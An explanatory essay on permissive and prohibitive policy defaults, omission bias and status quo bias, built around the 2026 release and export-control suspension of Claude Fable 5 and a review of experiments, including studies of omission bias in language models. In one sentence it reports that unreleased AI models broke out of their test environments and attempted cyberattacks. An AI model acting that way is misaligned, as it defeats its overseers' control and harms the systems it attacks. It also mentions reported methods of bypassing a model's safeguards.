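# Status quo defaults and omission bias in governing transformative technology

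## What a policy default is, and who acts when a technology race continues

A policy default is what happens under existing rules if no authorised body makes a further decision. Rules on new technology always contain a default, even if nobody designed it. A permissive default allows an activity unless an authority stops it, while a prohibitive default bars the activity until an authority approves it. Political scientists, psychologists and lawyers have studied why defaults tend to stay in place. One explanation is omission bias, the tendency to treat harm from not acting as more acceptable than equal or smaller harm from acting.

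The release of Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, on 9 June 2026 is an example of a permissive default. The model was more capable than any Anthropic had previously made generally available, according to the launch statement in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had first run its own safety evaluations and arranged outside adversarial testing. Anthropic did not need a federal licence. A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for developers to voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release. That part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models, according to its text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced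 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The US government had tested Fable 5 before launch, by Anthropic's account in Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, but no official had to approve the release and none stopped it.

### Definitions

The status quo is the current state of affairs. It often coincides with the policy default, and people use the two terms interchangeably, but they differ when a law has an expiry date. Such a law is part of the status quo while it is in force, even though the policy default is that it will expire.

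An omission is a failure to do something that one could have done. Without that condition, a government's omissions would be endless. In *Inaction and public policy*, McConnell and 't Hart (2019) count a non-intervention as policy inaction only if policymakers had another plausible course of action, on an issue at least potentially within their jurisdiction. Their example is a government that lets social services shrink by not adjusting them for inflation, which is inaction because it could plausibly have adjusted them. The fact that it didn't abolish every social service overnight, without warning, doesn't count as an omission because that wasn't a plausible option.

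Racing means developing a technology faster and less safely than one would if rivals were not also developing it. Even a slow laboratory may be racing if it would have gone slower and tested more without rivals. Working fast because customers are impatient does not count as racing in this sense. Outsiders have to infer racing from indirect evidence because nobody observes what developers would have done without rivals. A race can continue even under a prohibitive default if regulators grant approvals quickly or developers work in secret.

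Action and inaction can each keep the existing rules or change them.

| | By government action | By government inaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing rules kept** | A legislature votes to renew a surveillance law shortly before its expiry date. | No agency adds a condition to the release of Claude Fable 5, and developers remain free to release AI models without a licence. |
| **Existing rules changed** | The US Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement on two AI models that were under no export controls. | A legislature holds no vote on a law that gives regulators access to companies' technical data, and the law expires. |

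The expiring law shows most clearly that inaction is not the same as stability, but a rule's effect can also change less visibly, when circumstances change and the rule does not. This is called policy drift. The release of Fable 5 changed no rule, but it gave the public a more capable model than it had before. Similarly, in McConnell and 't Hart's example of shrinking social services, funding stays the same on paper but buys less each year. A duty to report AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would drift if developers learned to build equally capable models with less.

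### Developers, governments and the same race

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. People call their competition a race because they sell similar products and each release gives the others a new standard to beat. Governments talk about one another in the same way; Trump's June order refers to America's "global AI dominance". It is harder to establish whether the developers are racing in the strict sense, but some of their leaders' calls for slower development hint that they are. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* records that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all made such calls within a few days, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A company that asks for a general slowdown while keeping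 up its own pace behaves as a racer would, though public statements are easy to make and can have other motives.

While the race continues, developers take thousands of deliberate actions to build each model, such as ordering chips, hiring researchers, starting training runs, deciding how long to test and picking launch dates. They also choose how cautious to be. Anthropic set up Fable 5 to send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, and Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Investors and chip makers also act when they sign contracts. A government that allows all this may do nothing. Continuing the race is therefore an action by the developers and an omission by the government, and the phrase "letting the race continue" describes only the government's part.

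A developer can leave a technology race by ceasing its work, whereas a government that wants to end the race has to pass a law or issue an order. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". For a government under a permissive default, doing nothing maintains the current policy, so a preference for inaction and a preference for the existing course would both favour keeping that policy. A racing developer has to work constantly to maintain its current decision, so a preference for the existing course would favour continuing, while a preference for inaction would favour stopping. Findings about officials who leave a rule alone may therefore not carry over to executives who keep a training programme going.

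A government lets a technology race continue by omission only while the default is permissive, and a default can change in a day. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model for selected users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting the models or transferring them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. From then on, official inaction would have kept the restriction in force, and the department had to act again to lift it. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then Anthropic had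 added more safeguards, as Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported.

The letter also bears on whether the government's earlier restraint was an omission in McConnell and 't Hart's sense. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names a 2018 export control statute as the most likely legal basis, so officials probably could have intervened on 9 June without a new law, but they may not have had a reason to. According to Anthropic, the government was responding to reported methods of bypassing the model's safeguards, and no tester before launch had found a way to bypass them broadly.

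Fortune (2026) reported that industry insiders and policy experts reacted to the order with disbelief. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw should not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, though it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Just Security called on the department to explain itself, whereas leaving the release alone had required no explanation under the rules. Omission bias would predict this difference, but the order was also sudden, secret and unprecedented in breadth, which might be enough to explain the protest.

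The government does act in other areas of AI policy. Trump's order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also credits the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, and removing a constraint is an act. McConnell and 't Hart allow for a mix of action and inaction. In their example, a government reforms unemployment benefits and retraining but does nothing to create jobs. "The government lets them race" can therefore be accurate about the release of one model but misleading about AI policy as a whole.

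The written default may also differ from the one developers face. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and apparent limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Both Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* use the phrase "de facto licensing". If they are right, the default for the strongest models moved some way from permissive towards prohibitive, which a reader could not learn from the text of the order.

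### Three kinds of government inaction

A government that does nothing about a race may have decided to permit it, may never have examined the matter, or may have tried to act and failed. McConnell and 't Hart divide inaction more finely into five types, which fit within these three.

Permission after deliberation includes what McConnell and 't Hart call calculated inaction, such as waiting for better evidence, and ideological inaction, which comes from convictions about what the state should leave to markets or citizens. The licensing disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 belongs here because such a clause is written deliberately, and the Hoover Institution notes that the order was a scaled-back version of a more ambitious draft that the president had withdrawn. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a Technology Liberation Front essay, the policy analyst Adam Thierer defends this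 sort of permission, arguing that developers learn by trial and error and that a prohibitive default prevents inventions whose absence people rarely notice. Thierer would still keep the prohibitive default for a minority of cases, including autonomous weapons, where the harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. McConnell and 't Hart have some sympathy with the objection that a considered refusal to regulate is really an action, but they still call it inaction because the policymakers commit no resources, propose no bills and issue no orders.

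Unexamined permission differs from deliberate permission because there was no decision to defend. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their laboratory subjects always had an explicit alternative to the status quo. In ordinary life, people may not notice that there is anything to decide, which makes the status quo even more likely to prevail. Organisations can have the same problem. McConnell and 't Hart cite a study which found that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Central Intelligence Agency was still so absorbed in Cold War thinking that it could not acknowledge and act on the threat from al-Qaeda. Deliberate permission can also become unexamined as the people who weighed it move on. Thierer argues against rigid rules by citing a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated. But a decision not to regulate can just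 as easily remain in place after the reasons for it no longer apply.

Some action is attempted but blocked, or fails for lack of money or workable tools. It can be blocked by a formal vote, by a stalemate between departments, or well before either. In the 1960s and 1970s political scientists began to study "non-decisions", grievances that never reached the agenda. One of their cases was air pollution in Gary, Indiana. One level of government can also try to hold back another, as with a December 2025 executive order, listed by the Hoover Institution, that sought to override state regulation of AI. The order did not produce general inaction. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

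The three kinds of inaction can look the same from outside, and the people involved have reasons to misdescribe them. An official who gives way to a powerful lobby may claim to have done so reluctantly, but giving way was also the easiest course and in that sense a choice. McConnell and 't Hart therefore treat the motive for inaction as open to dispute. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Telling officials that they are making a choice informs only those who had not noticed it. Officials who have already weighed the matter would need a better argument, and those blocked by opponents would need votes, money or legal powers.

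### Two questions

A policy default may persist because people prefer the existing state more than its merits justify, which is status quo bias, or because they judge omissions leniently. It may also persist because it is hard to get legislatures to act, or because it is a good rule, and in those cases its persistence is not evidence of bias.

The second question is whether calling inaction a choice changes what people do. Officials might accept that permitting a technology is an action and permit it anyway. Developers already know that they are training and releasing models, so it is not obvious what the word "choice" would add for them, unless they have come to see the race as something that happens to them.

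## How strongly people favour inaction, the existing state and the preset option

Bias must be strong enough to change decisions before it can help explain why a policy default persists. Researchers have measured three easily confused effects in individuals. Suppose an employee stays in a pension fund. If she has status quo bias, she favours the fund because she already has it. If she has omission bias, she finds a loss from staying more acceptable than an equal loss from leaving. If a default effect influenced her, she joined because her employer had preselected the fund on a form.

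### Status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard University. Each problem had a neutral version, in which every option was new, and a status quo version, in which one option was already in place. In the neutral version of one problem, the student had inherited some money and had to choose an investment, such as shares in a moderate-risk company. In the status quo version, the student had inherited a portfolio with a large holding in one of the same investments, and switching cost next to nothing. Each student saw only one version of a given problem, so the bias is measured by comparing groups.

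Students were usually most likely to choose an option when it was the status quo and least likely when a different option was. For example, 18 percent chose a 70–30 split of a safety budget when all four splits were new, compared with 52 percent when 70–30 was the existing split and 16 percent when the budget already had a different split. The same ordering held for 46 of the 66 options in the questionnaire.

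Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations. *N* is the share of people who choose an option when every option is new, *S* is the share who choose it when it is the status quo, and *A* is the share who choose it when another option is the status quo.

*S* = 0.17 + 0.83*N*

*A* = 0.83*N*

If two options are equally popular when neither is the status quo, making one the status quo gives it about 59 percent of choices and leaves the other with 41 percent. The relative gap is wider when there are more options. With four equally popular options, the status quo gets 38.5 percent and each of the others gets 20.5 percent. An option that only 9 percent of people would choose if there were no status quo could still narrowly win a four-way contest as the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser used an election to illustrate these numbers but did not claim to explain real elections.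 If the same arithmetic applied to legislatures, an existing rule would be safest when its critics disagreed about what should replace it.

Past policy also influenced students who could choose any point on a scale. They played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and local farmers during a shortage. The versions differed only in how much the previous commissioner had given the town. On average, students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous amount was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. About a quarter of the difference in past policy carried over into the new decision. The evidence was weaker in a task where students created the status quo themselves by leasing aircraft for an airline in two successive years. Their first-year choice had a statistically significant effect on the second in only two of the four versions.

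The questionnaire involved no money, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in the health plans of Harvard employees. They compared existing employees with new ones, who had no plan already in place. In 1986, 12 percent of new enrolees aged 32 to 41 chose the plan that had dominated at the start of the decade, compared with 33 percent of those the same age who had enrolled before 1980. Only about 4 percent of employees switched plans in a typical year. Some may have stayed to keep their doctor, which would be a good reason rather than a bias. Many members of the old plan did move to a cheaper version of it when one became available, so they were not averse to every change.

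Retirement saving is a less clear case. Once a year, members of a large US pension scheme for teachers could change how they divided their contributions between shares and other assets, at no cost. Only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so, after an average of 12 years in the scheme. However, new members divided their money in much the same way as long-standing members, who may therefore have kept their original split because their preferences were stable. They probably did not keep it out of careful thought, since only a third of members considered their original choice informed.

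In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) replicated four of the original problems with two groups of just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for the bias in the problems about a budget, an investment and a university job, but little in the one about the colour of a car, perhaps because people already know which colours they like. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had likewise found the bias to be weaker where preferences were stronger.

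#### Why people keep what they have

Some reasons for keeping the status quo are rational. Switching can be expensive, the alternatives may be uncertain, and comparing them takes time. People may also infer that somebody chose the existing option for a good reason. Samuelson and Zeckhauser designed most of their problems so that switching was free and the descriptions gave no extra information about the status quo. They concluded that rational explanations could not account for the whole effect, although some students may have read unstated advantages into the existing option.

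Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. A person who treats the status quo as the reference point counts whatever she gives up by switching as a loss. In one problem, students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a better-located new one. Those in the older building would have paid about 10 percent of the rent to move to the new one, while those in the new building wanted a 22 percent rent reduction to move to the older one. But loss aversion is unlikely to be the only cause of status quo bias, because the bias also appeared in the budget problem, which described no gains or losses.

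People also become committed to their past decisions, perhaps because they want to justify money already spent, appear consistent or avoid regretting a change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought regret probably played a part in the problems about investments, company bids and university jobs, where a change could visibly turn out badly. They expected the bias to be stronger in real life, where people may have lived with the existing option for years and others may know they chose it.

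### Omission bias

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, studied decisions about a vaccine that could itself kill a child. In one of the experiments, described by Baron and Ritov (1994) in *Reference points and omission bias*, participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but cause some deaths. They gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave a figure well below 9, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. Someone with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, even though it would reduce the child's risk of death by 40 percent. Some participants would not accept any risk from the vaccine.

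People's reluctance to vaccinate depended on how they thought about the victims. It grew when the vaccine endangered only a group of children whom no test could identify, even though the overall risk was the same. It shrank sharply when the experimenters said that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of flu. Regulators of new technology can rarely give that reassurance, because the people a product harms are often not the people it helps.

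Some evidence suggests that omission bias affects real vaccination decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias were more resistant to the vaccine. But these readers may have had unusually strong views on vaccination, and a correlation cannot show whether the bias caused the resistance.

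Other experiments asked for moral judgements instead of decisions. In a story from 1991, a tennis player called John wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make the opponent ill. John recommends the dressing in one ending, while in another the opponent orders it himself and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, 23 saw no difference, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The bias in that group therefore came from a minority of participants.

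#### Objections and replies

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that the vaccination experiments had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, and that such a reluctance would not necessarily be a bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, summarise several criticisms from this debate. People find it hard to name the exact risk at which they would stop vaccinating, and they might answer differently if simply asked whether they would vaccinate. Questions about a child's death may also bring out fixed beliefs that have little to do with action and inaction. People who read the active and passive versions of a story side by side may notice the contrast and exaggerate it.

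Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new experiments in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. They addressed the problems of method and still found omission bias. They also found a small preference for whatever is normal, but it could not explain the omission bias. They conceded that some people showed the opposite tendency, a bias towards action, and that omission bias seemed to depend mostly on whether a person caused harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acted. They argued that omission bias would still be a cause for concern even if only a substantial minority had it.

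Jamison and colleagues avoided side-by-side comparison by showing each of 313 Americans only one version of the tennis story. Participants still judged harmful acts to be more immoral than harmful omissions, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more and had done more to cause it. It is reasonable to blame someone more for a more deliberate harm, so part of what looks like omission bias may be an inference about intent.

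The best overall estimate comes from *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), which combined 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people judged acts more harshly than equivalent omissions by 0.45 standard deviations (*g* = 0.45, 95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person judging an act is harsher than about 67 percent of people judging an equivalent omission. The confidence interval corresponds to a range from 56 to 78 percent, so the true effect could be slight or large. Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results selectively, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

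The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Studies of how harshly people condemn an official's mistake may therefore overstate how much those people would avoid acting if the decision were theirs.

### Inaction that brings change

In most experiments on status quo bias, keeping the existing state requires no action, so the results could come from omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with stories in which a change would happen unless someone acted to prevent it. Participants preferred inaction, although people who mainly wanted to preserve the status quo would have acted. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from action, whether the action changed the existing state or preserved it.

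According to Baron and Ritov's later summary, participants in the 1992 study showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action. They preferred the option that required no action when both led to something new. Ritov and Baron concluded that status quo bias was largely a result of omission bias. But in a 1994 study that Baron and Ritov discuss, Maurice Schweitzer found that some people favoured the status quo even when keeping it required action. Baron and Ritov also found a status quo bias separate from omission bias in their own 1994 experiments.

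| What each option requires | What people preferred |
|---|---|
| Inaction keeps the existing state and action changes it. | People preferred to keep the existing state. |
| Action keeps the existing state and inaction changes it. | People preferred to let the change happen. |
| Both keeping and changing the existing state require action. | Ritov and Baron found no preference, while Schweitzer found a preference for the existing state. |
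| Both action and inaction lead to something new. | People preferred the result of inaction. |

The situation in the second row resembles that of a law about to expire. If legislators behaved like these participants, some would let the law lapse even though they would not have voted to repeal it. A preference for the existing state would instead favour renewal.

#### Regret and reference points

Norm theory, one explanation for omission bias, holds that people treat inaction as normal and can easily imagine not having done what they did. An action that turns out badly therefore produces more regret than an omission with the same result. The theory also predicts that a successful action produces more satisfaction than a successful omission.

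Baron and Ritov asked 62 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel which of two investors would feel better. Each investor had made 6,000 shekels but could have made 10,000, and one had kept his shares while the other had switched to new ones. Two-thirds of the students chose the investor who had kept his shares. When both investors had instead made the better choice, 58 percent chose the one who had switched, although this preference was not statistically significant. It made no difference whether the investors had gained or lost money overall.

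The comparison with what might have happened also mattered in Ritov and Baron (1995), *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*. Participants thought changing a production process was better than leaving it alone when the manager did not know how things would turn out, but they thought the opposite when the manager had learned that leaving it alone would have worked even better. Omission bias therefore depends on the circumstances, and it may be stronger where people can see what the rejected option would have achieved.

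Regret does not always follow this pattern. In Jamison and colleagues' replication, participants expected slightly more regret after a harmful omission than after a harmful act. The people in the replication's stories wanted to do harm, whereas the investors had only made a mistake, which may explain the difference.

### Default effects

A default effect occurs when presetting an option makes people more likely to end up with it. Across 58 experiments and field studies with 73,675 participants, the average effect was *d* = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), measured in standard deviations, as for omission bias. Results varied widely. Most studies found a positive effect, several found no significant effect, and two found that presetting an option made it less popular. Defaults had a larger effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones. The average may be too high,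 because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

Car insurance in two US states is an example of governments setting defaults. According to Xiao and colleagues, drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75 percent kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had a limited right unless they paid more for a full one, and only 20 percent did. The two populations may have differed in other ways, but their views on lawsuits are unlikely to have differed by 55 percentage points.

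People may accept a default because changing it can take effort, such as reading a form or comparing prices. Effort alone cannot explain every case, since people often keep a preset value when changing it would be easy. They may also take the default as advice from whoever set it, or treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching. In the 58 studies, defaults that worked through implied advice or a sense of possession had larger effects.

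The effect of a preset option can also fade. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, review experiments in which people draw from a shared resource. At first, a preset amount changed how much people took, but its influence declined over repeated rounds after the experimenters removed it. People who see the results of their choices may rely less on the preset amount.

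These results apply most directly to citizens who choose within rules that somebody else has set, such as drivers filling in an insurance form, whereas a government can rewrite the rules. A permissive default for a new technology often exists only because nobody has legislated, so it does not reflect anyone's advice. Officials might still assume that their predecessors had a reason for leaving the technology alone.

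### Language models

If officials consult an AI model about whether to intervene, its advice may also be biased towards inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to language models and to people. In their first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the human participants and usually endorsed inaction. A second study with 490 people replicated this result and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Rewording a question to reverse the meaning of "no" could change a model's advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models had both biases even in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a roommate, where the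 human participants had neither.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used a larger set of 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model has to say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it is choosing inaction rather than an outcome. Lee and colleagues counted only such pairs as omission bias.

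The eight models in the main test gave these answers in 6 to 55 percent of dilemmas. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates of 6 to 25 percent. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which different ethical theories disagreed, which made the bias look more common. The average for the eight models was 30 percent on the selected dilemmas but 17 percent on a random sample from the full pool. None of the thirteen models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so current rates may be lower.

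Lee and colleagues also tried several ways of reducing the bias. The table gives the average results for the eight models.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly. | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason step by step first. | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first. | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against your first answer. | 40% | 5% | 54% |
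| Imagine that the default were reversed. | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Asking models to imagine the opposite default nearly doubled their bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a tentative answer in favour of inaction then finds reasons to support it. Asking models to reason before answering worked better, although part of the improvement came from models that switched to recommending action in both versions. It is unclear whether people would respond to these instructions in the same way.

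Models are also sensitive to preset options. Montero-Porras and colleagues asked seven models how much to take from a shared resource, on a scale from 0 to 30, and sometimes filled in a number beforehand. One such number was 26, which fit no sensible strategy. GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 27 percent when told that the number was preselected and could be changed, and 88 percent when told that it was pre-filled and could be kept or replaced. In Cherep and colleagues' *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), every model responded more strongly than people to defaults or other nudges in at least one way.

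Such sensitivity makes it hard to assign a fixed level of bias to any model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), models reproduced human status quo bias accurately when told to act like people, but exaggerated it when told to act with biases. An official seeking advice from a model on a policy default would do well to ask the question in both directions and compare the answers.

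### From individuals to governments

The people in these experiments were mostly students, employees and online volunteers, and none was deciding on behalf of a government. Some of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students were training for public service, and in a few problems the students played officials, but their answers had no consequences. Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that the experiments alone could not settle how much status quo bias matters in public decisions, where the effects could plausibly be weaker or stronger.

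Governments have staff who can study the alternatives. This should reduce any bias caused by the effort of comparing options, but only if someone asks for the comparison. Staff are also likely to know the current rule better than its possible replacements, which favours the current rule. That may be sensible for an established product, because a rule that has worked for years will probably keep working. The argument is weaker for a technology that changes quickly, because experience with the rule may come from much less powerful versions.

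The evidence from Harvard's health plans suggests that status quo bias persists when choices have real consequences. Economists have often objected to laboratory experiments on the grounds that people choose more carefully when real resources are at risk, and higher stakes might likewise make officials more careful. Samuelson and Zeckhauser replied that status quo bias is unlike an error in arithmetic, which people correct once they see it. When they explained their results to their students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they personally would. However, governments have better reasons for caution than a student choosing an imaginary investment, because a mistaken law can harm millions of people and be hard to undo.

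Voting does not cancel a bias that most voters share, although deliberation can expose weak reasons for keeping a rule. Suppose 101 legislators are evenly divided on the merits of two policies, but status quo bias gives each a 59 percent chance of voting for the existing one. If they vote independently, the existing policy will win about 97 percent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real legislators follow parties and leaders. Vetoes can also protect an existing law even when most members want to change it.

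Accountability can also strengthen officials' attachment to a past decision, because reversing it may look like admitting that it was wrong. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the investigation into the failure of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even when it discovered safety flaws. In that case the attachment favoured further action. An agency with a large AI programme of its own might likewise continue it despite safety flaws, whereas an agency that had only left private developers alone would have less to defend.

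Officials may instead prefer inaction because they expect more blame for harm they cause than for harm they allow. The difference will depend on what the public thinks their job is. A bystander who fails to prevent an accident has usually broken no duty, but a safety inspector may have. Yeung and colleagues found some evidence that a person's role changes the size of omission bias, though they had too few studies to be sure. Baron and Ritov's later work suggests that people mainly condemn direct harm. If so, they may be almost as lenient towards a regulator who approves a dangerous product as towards one who never examined it, because the manufacturer directly causes the harm in both cases.

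## Experiments that turn inaction into a visible choice

In most experiments on omission bias, a person who does nothing leaves no sign of having decided anything. The same is true of a government that never takes up a question. If people excuse omissions partly because they cannot see a decision, making officials record their inaction might change how others judge them, and perhaps what the officials do.

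### Omissions that leave evidence

*The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) tested the idea that people condemn omissions less because omissions leave little evidence of wrongdoing. Accusing someone is risky unless others support the accusation. Someone who failed to help can say he froze or misunderstood, and an accuser may have no evidence to the contrary.

In the experiments, some people who could have rescued a victim instead pressed a button to opt out. The button clearly had no effect on the victim and only added physical evidence of a decision, but participants judged the people who pressed it as harshly as people who had directly caused a death. The paper concludes that an omission reduces condemnation only if it does not cause the harm and leaves little or no evidence that anyone made a choice.

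Knowing that an omission was deliberate may not have the same effect. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, asked 151 students to rate active and passive versions of 12 offences, such as theft, littering and injuring someone. In the passive versions, the person foresaw the offence and chose to let it happen. The students still judged the omission less wrong for 11 of the 12 offences. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, they rated an injury 20 on average when a person caused it by acting and 12 when by omission. The button may have mattered more because it was evidence that could persuade other people. If so, a minister who failed to act would attract more blame if there were a document with the minister's signature than if people widely believed the minister had considered the matter.

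People punish omissions they can see, but less than they punish acts. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had 210 people play a game for real money in groups of five. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units of game money, which cost a victim 120. In one version, two other players could then restore the victim's money by pressing a green button, at a total cost of 40 units. A bystander who knew what everyone had done proposed fines for the player who pressed red and for those who did not press green. The victim could accept or reject the proposal.

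Bystanders preferred to fine the player who pressed red, but they also fined the others substantially. Those who thought it equally fair to punish both were the most likely to punish both. The players who failed to help could never hide it, so we cannot tell from this game how much visibility mattered.

Handfield and colleagues offer another reason why people punish acts more than omissions. If someone drops litter on a beach, one person dropped it but everyone nearby could have picked it up, so it is easier to punish the litterer. The bystanders in the experiment leaned slightly towards punishing whichever group was smaller. By the same reasoning, it is easier to blame one official who had to decide about a technology than several hundred legislators who might have raised it. People also tend to see an omission as more of a cause if it breaks a duty. If Bob promised to water some plants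 and they die, people blame his failure to water them more than a neighbour's. A record of inaction would therefore probably count more against an official whose job was to decide.

### A game with a silent way to take money

Another experiment, with 225 online participants, tested whether people take advantage of this leniency. One player, the owner, received a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to click to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, a computer program removed 15 cents and gave the taker the other 85, leaving the owner with nothing.

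Letting the time run out was worse for both players than taking 90 cents. The taker got 5 cents less, and concern for the owner was a further reason not to do it. Even so, 28 percent of takers let the time run out when nobody could punish them, while 64 percent took 90 cents and 8 percent took 10 cents.

In the other condition, takers knew that a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from their earnings at no cost. The share who let the time run out rose to 51 percent, while 46 percent took 90 cents and 3 percent took 10 cents.

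In a follow-up, takers could get the 85 cents only by openly choosing it. Fifteen percent did so when a third player could punish them, compared with 6 percent when nobody could, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table shows how the third players treated each way of taking most of the money.

| What the taker did | Amount taken | Average deduction | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
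| Took 90 cents in the original game | 90¢ | 20.8¢ | 69.2¢ |
| Let the time run out in the original game | 85¢ | 14.4¢ | 70.6¢ |
| Took 90 cents in the follow-up | 90¢ | 18.7¢ | 71.3¢ |
| Openly chose the 85 cents in the follow-up | 85¢ | 29.9¢ | 55.1¢ |

In the original game, the smaller deduction slightly more than offset the 5 cents the taker lost by waiting. In the follow-up, third players deducted nearly the maximum from anyone who openly chose the same result.

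A second experiment, with 186 people, added the option of an equal split. When a third player could punish takers, the share who let the time run out rose from 21 to 49 percent, and the share who split the money equally fell from 32 to 17 percent. The threat of punishment therefore did not make takers fairer when they could let the time run out instead. However, each condition had only a few dozen takers, and the fall in equal splits could be due to chance.

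The owners judged letting the time run out to be about as wrong as taking 90 cents. On a seven-point scale of wrongness in the first experiment, they gave the two 4.4 and 4.6, which was not a significant difference, while third players gave them 4.3 and 5.5. People harmed by a technology may likewise care little whether the government acted or stood by, while the rest of the public may be more forgiving of inaction.

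### Strategy or mistake

The researchers concluded that people choose omissions to avoid condemnation and punishment. On this view, "omission bias" is a misleading name, because someone who expects less blame for doing nothing is responding sensibly to other people. The threat of punishment made omissions more common, which would be hard to explain if they were simply errors.

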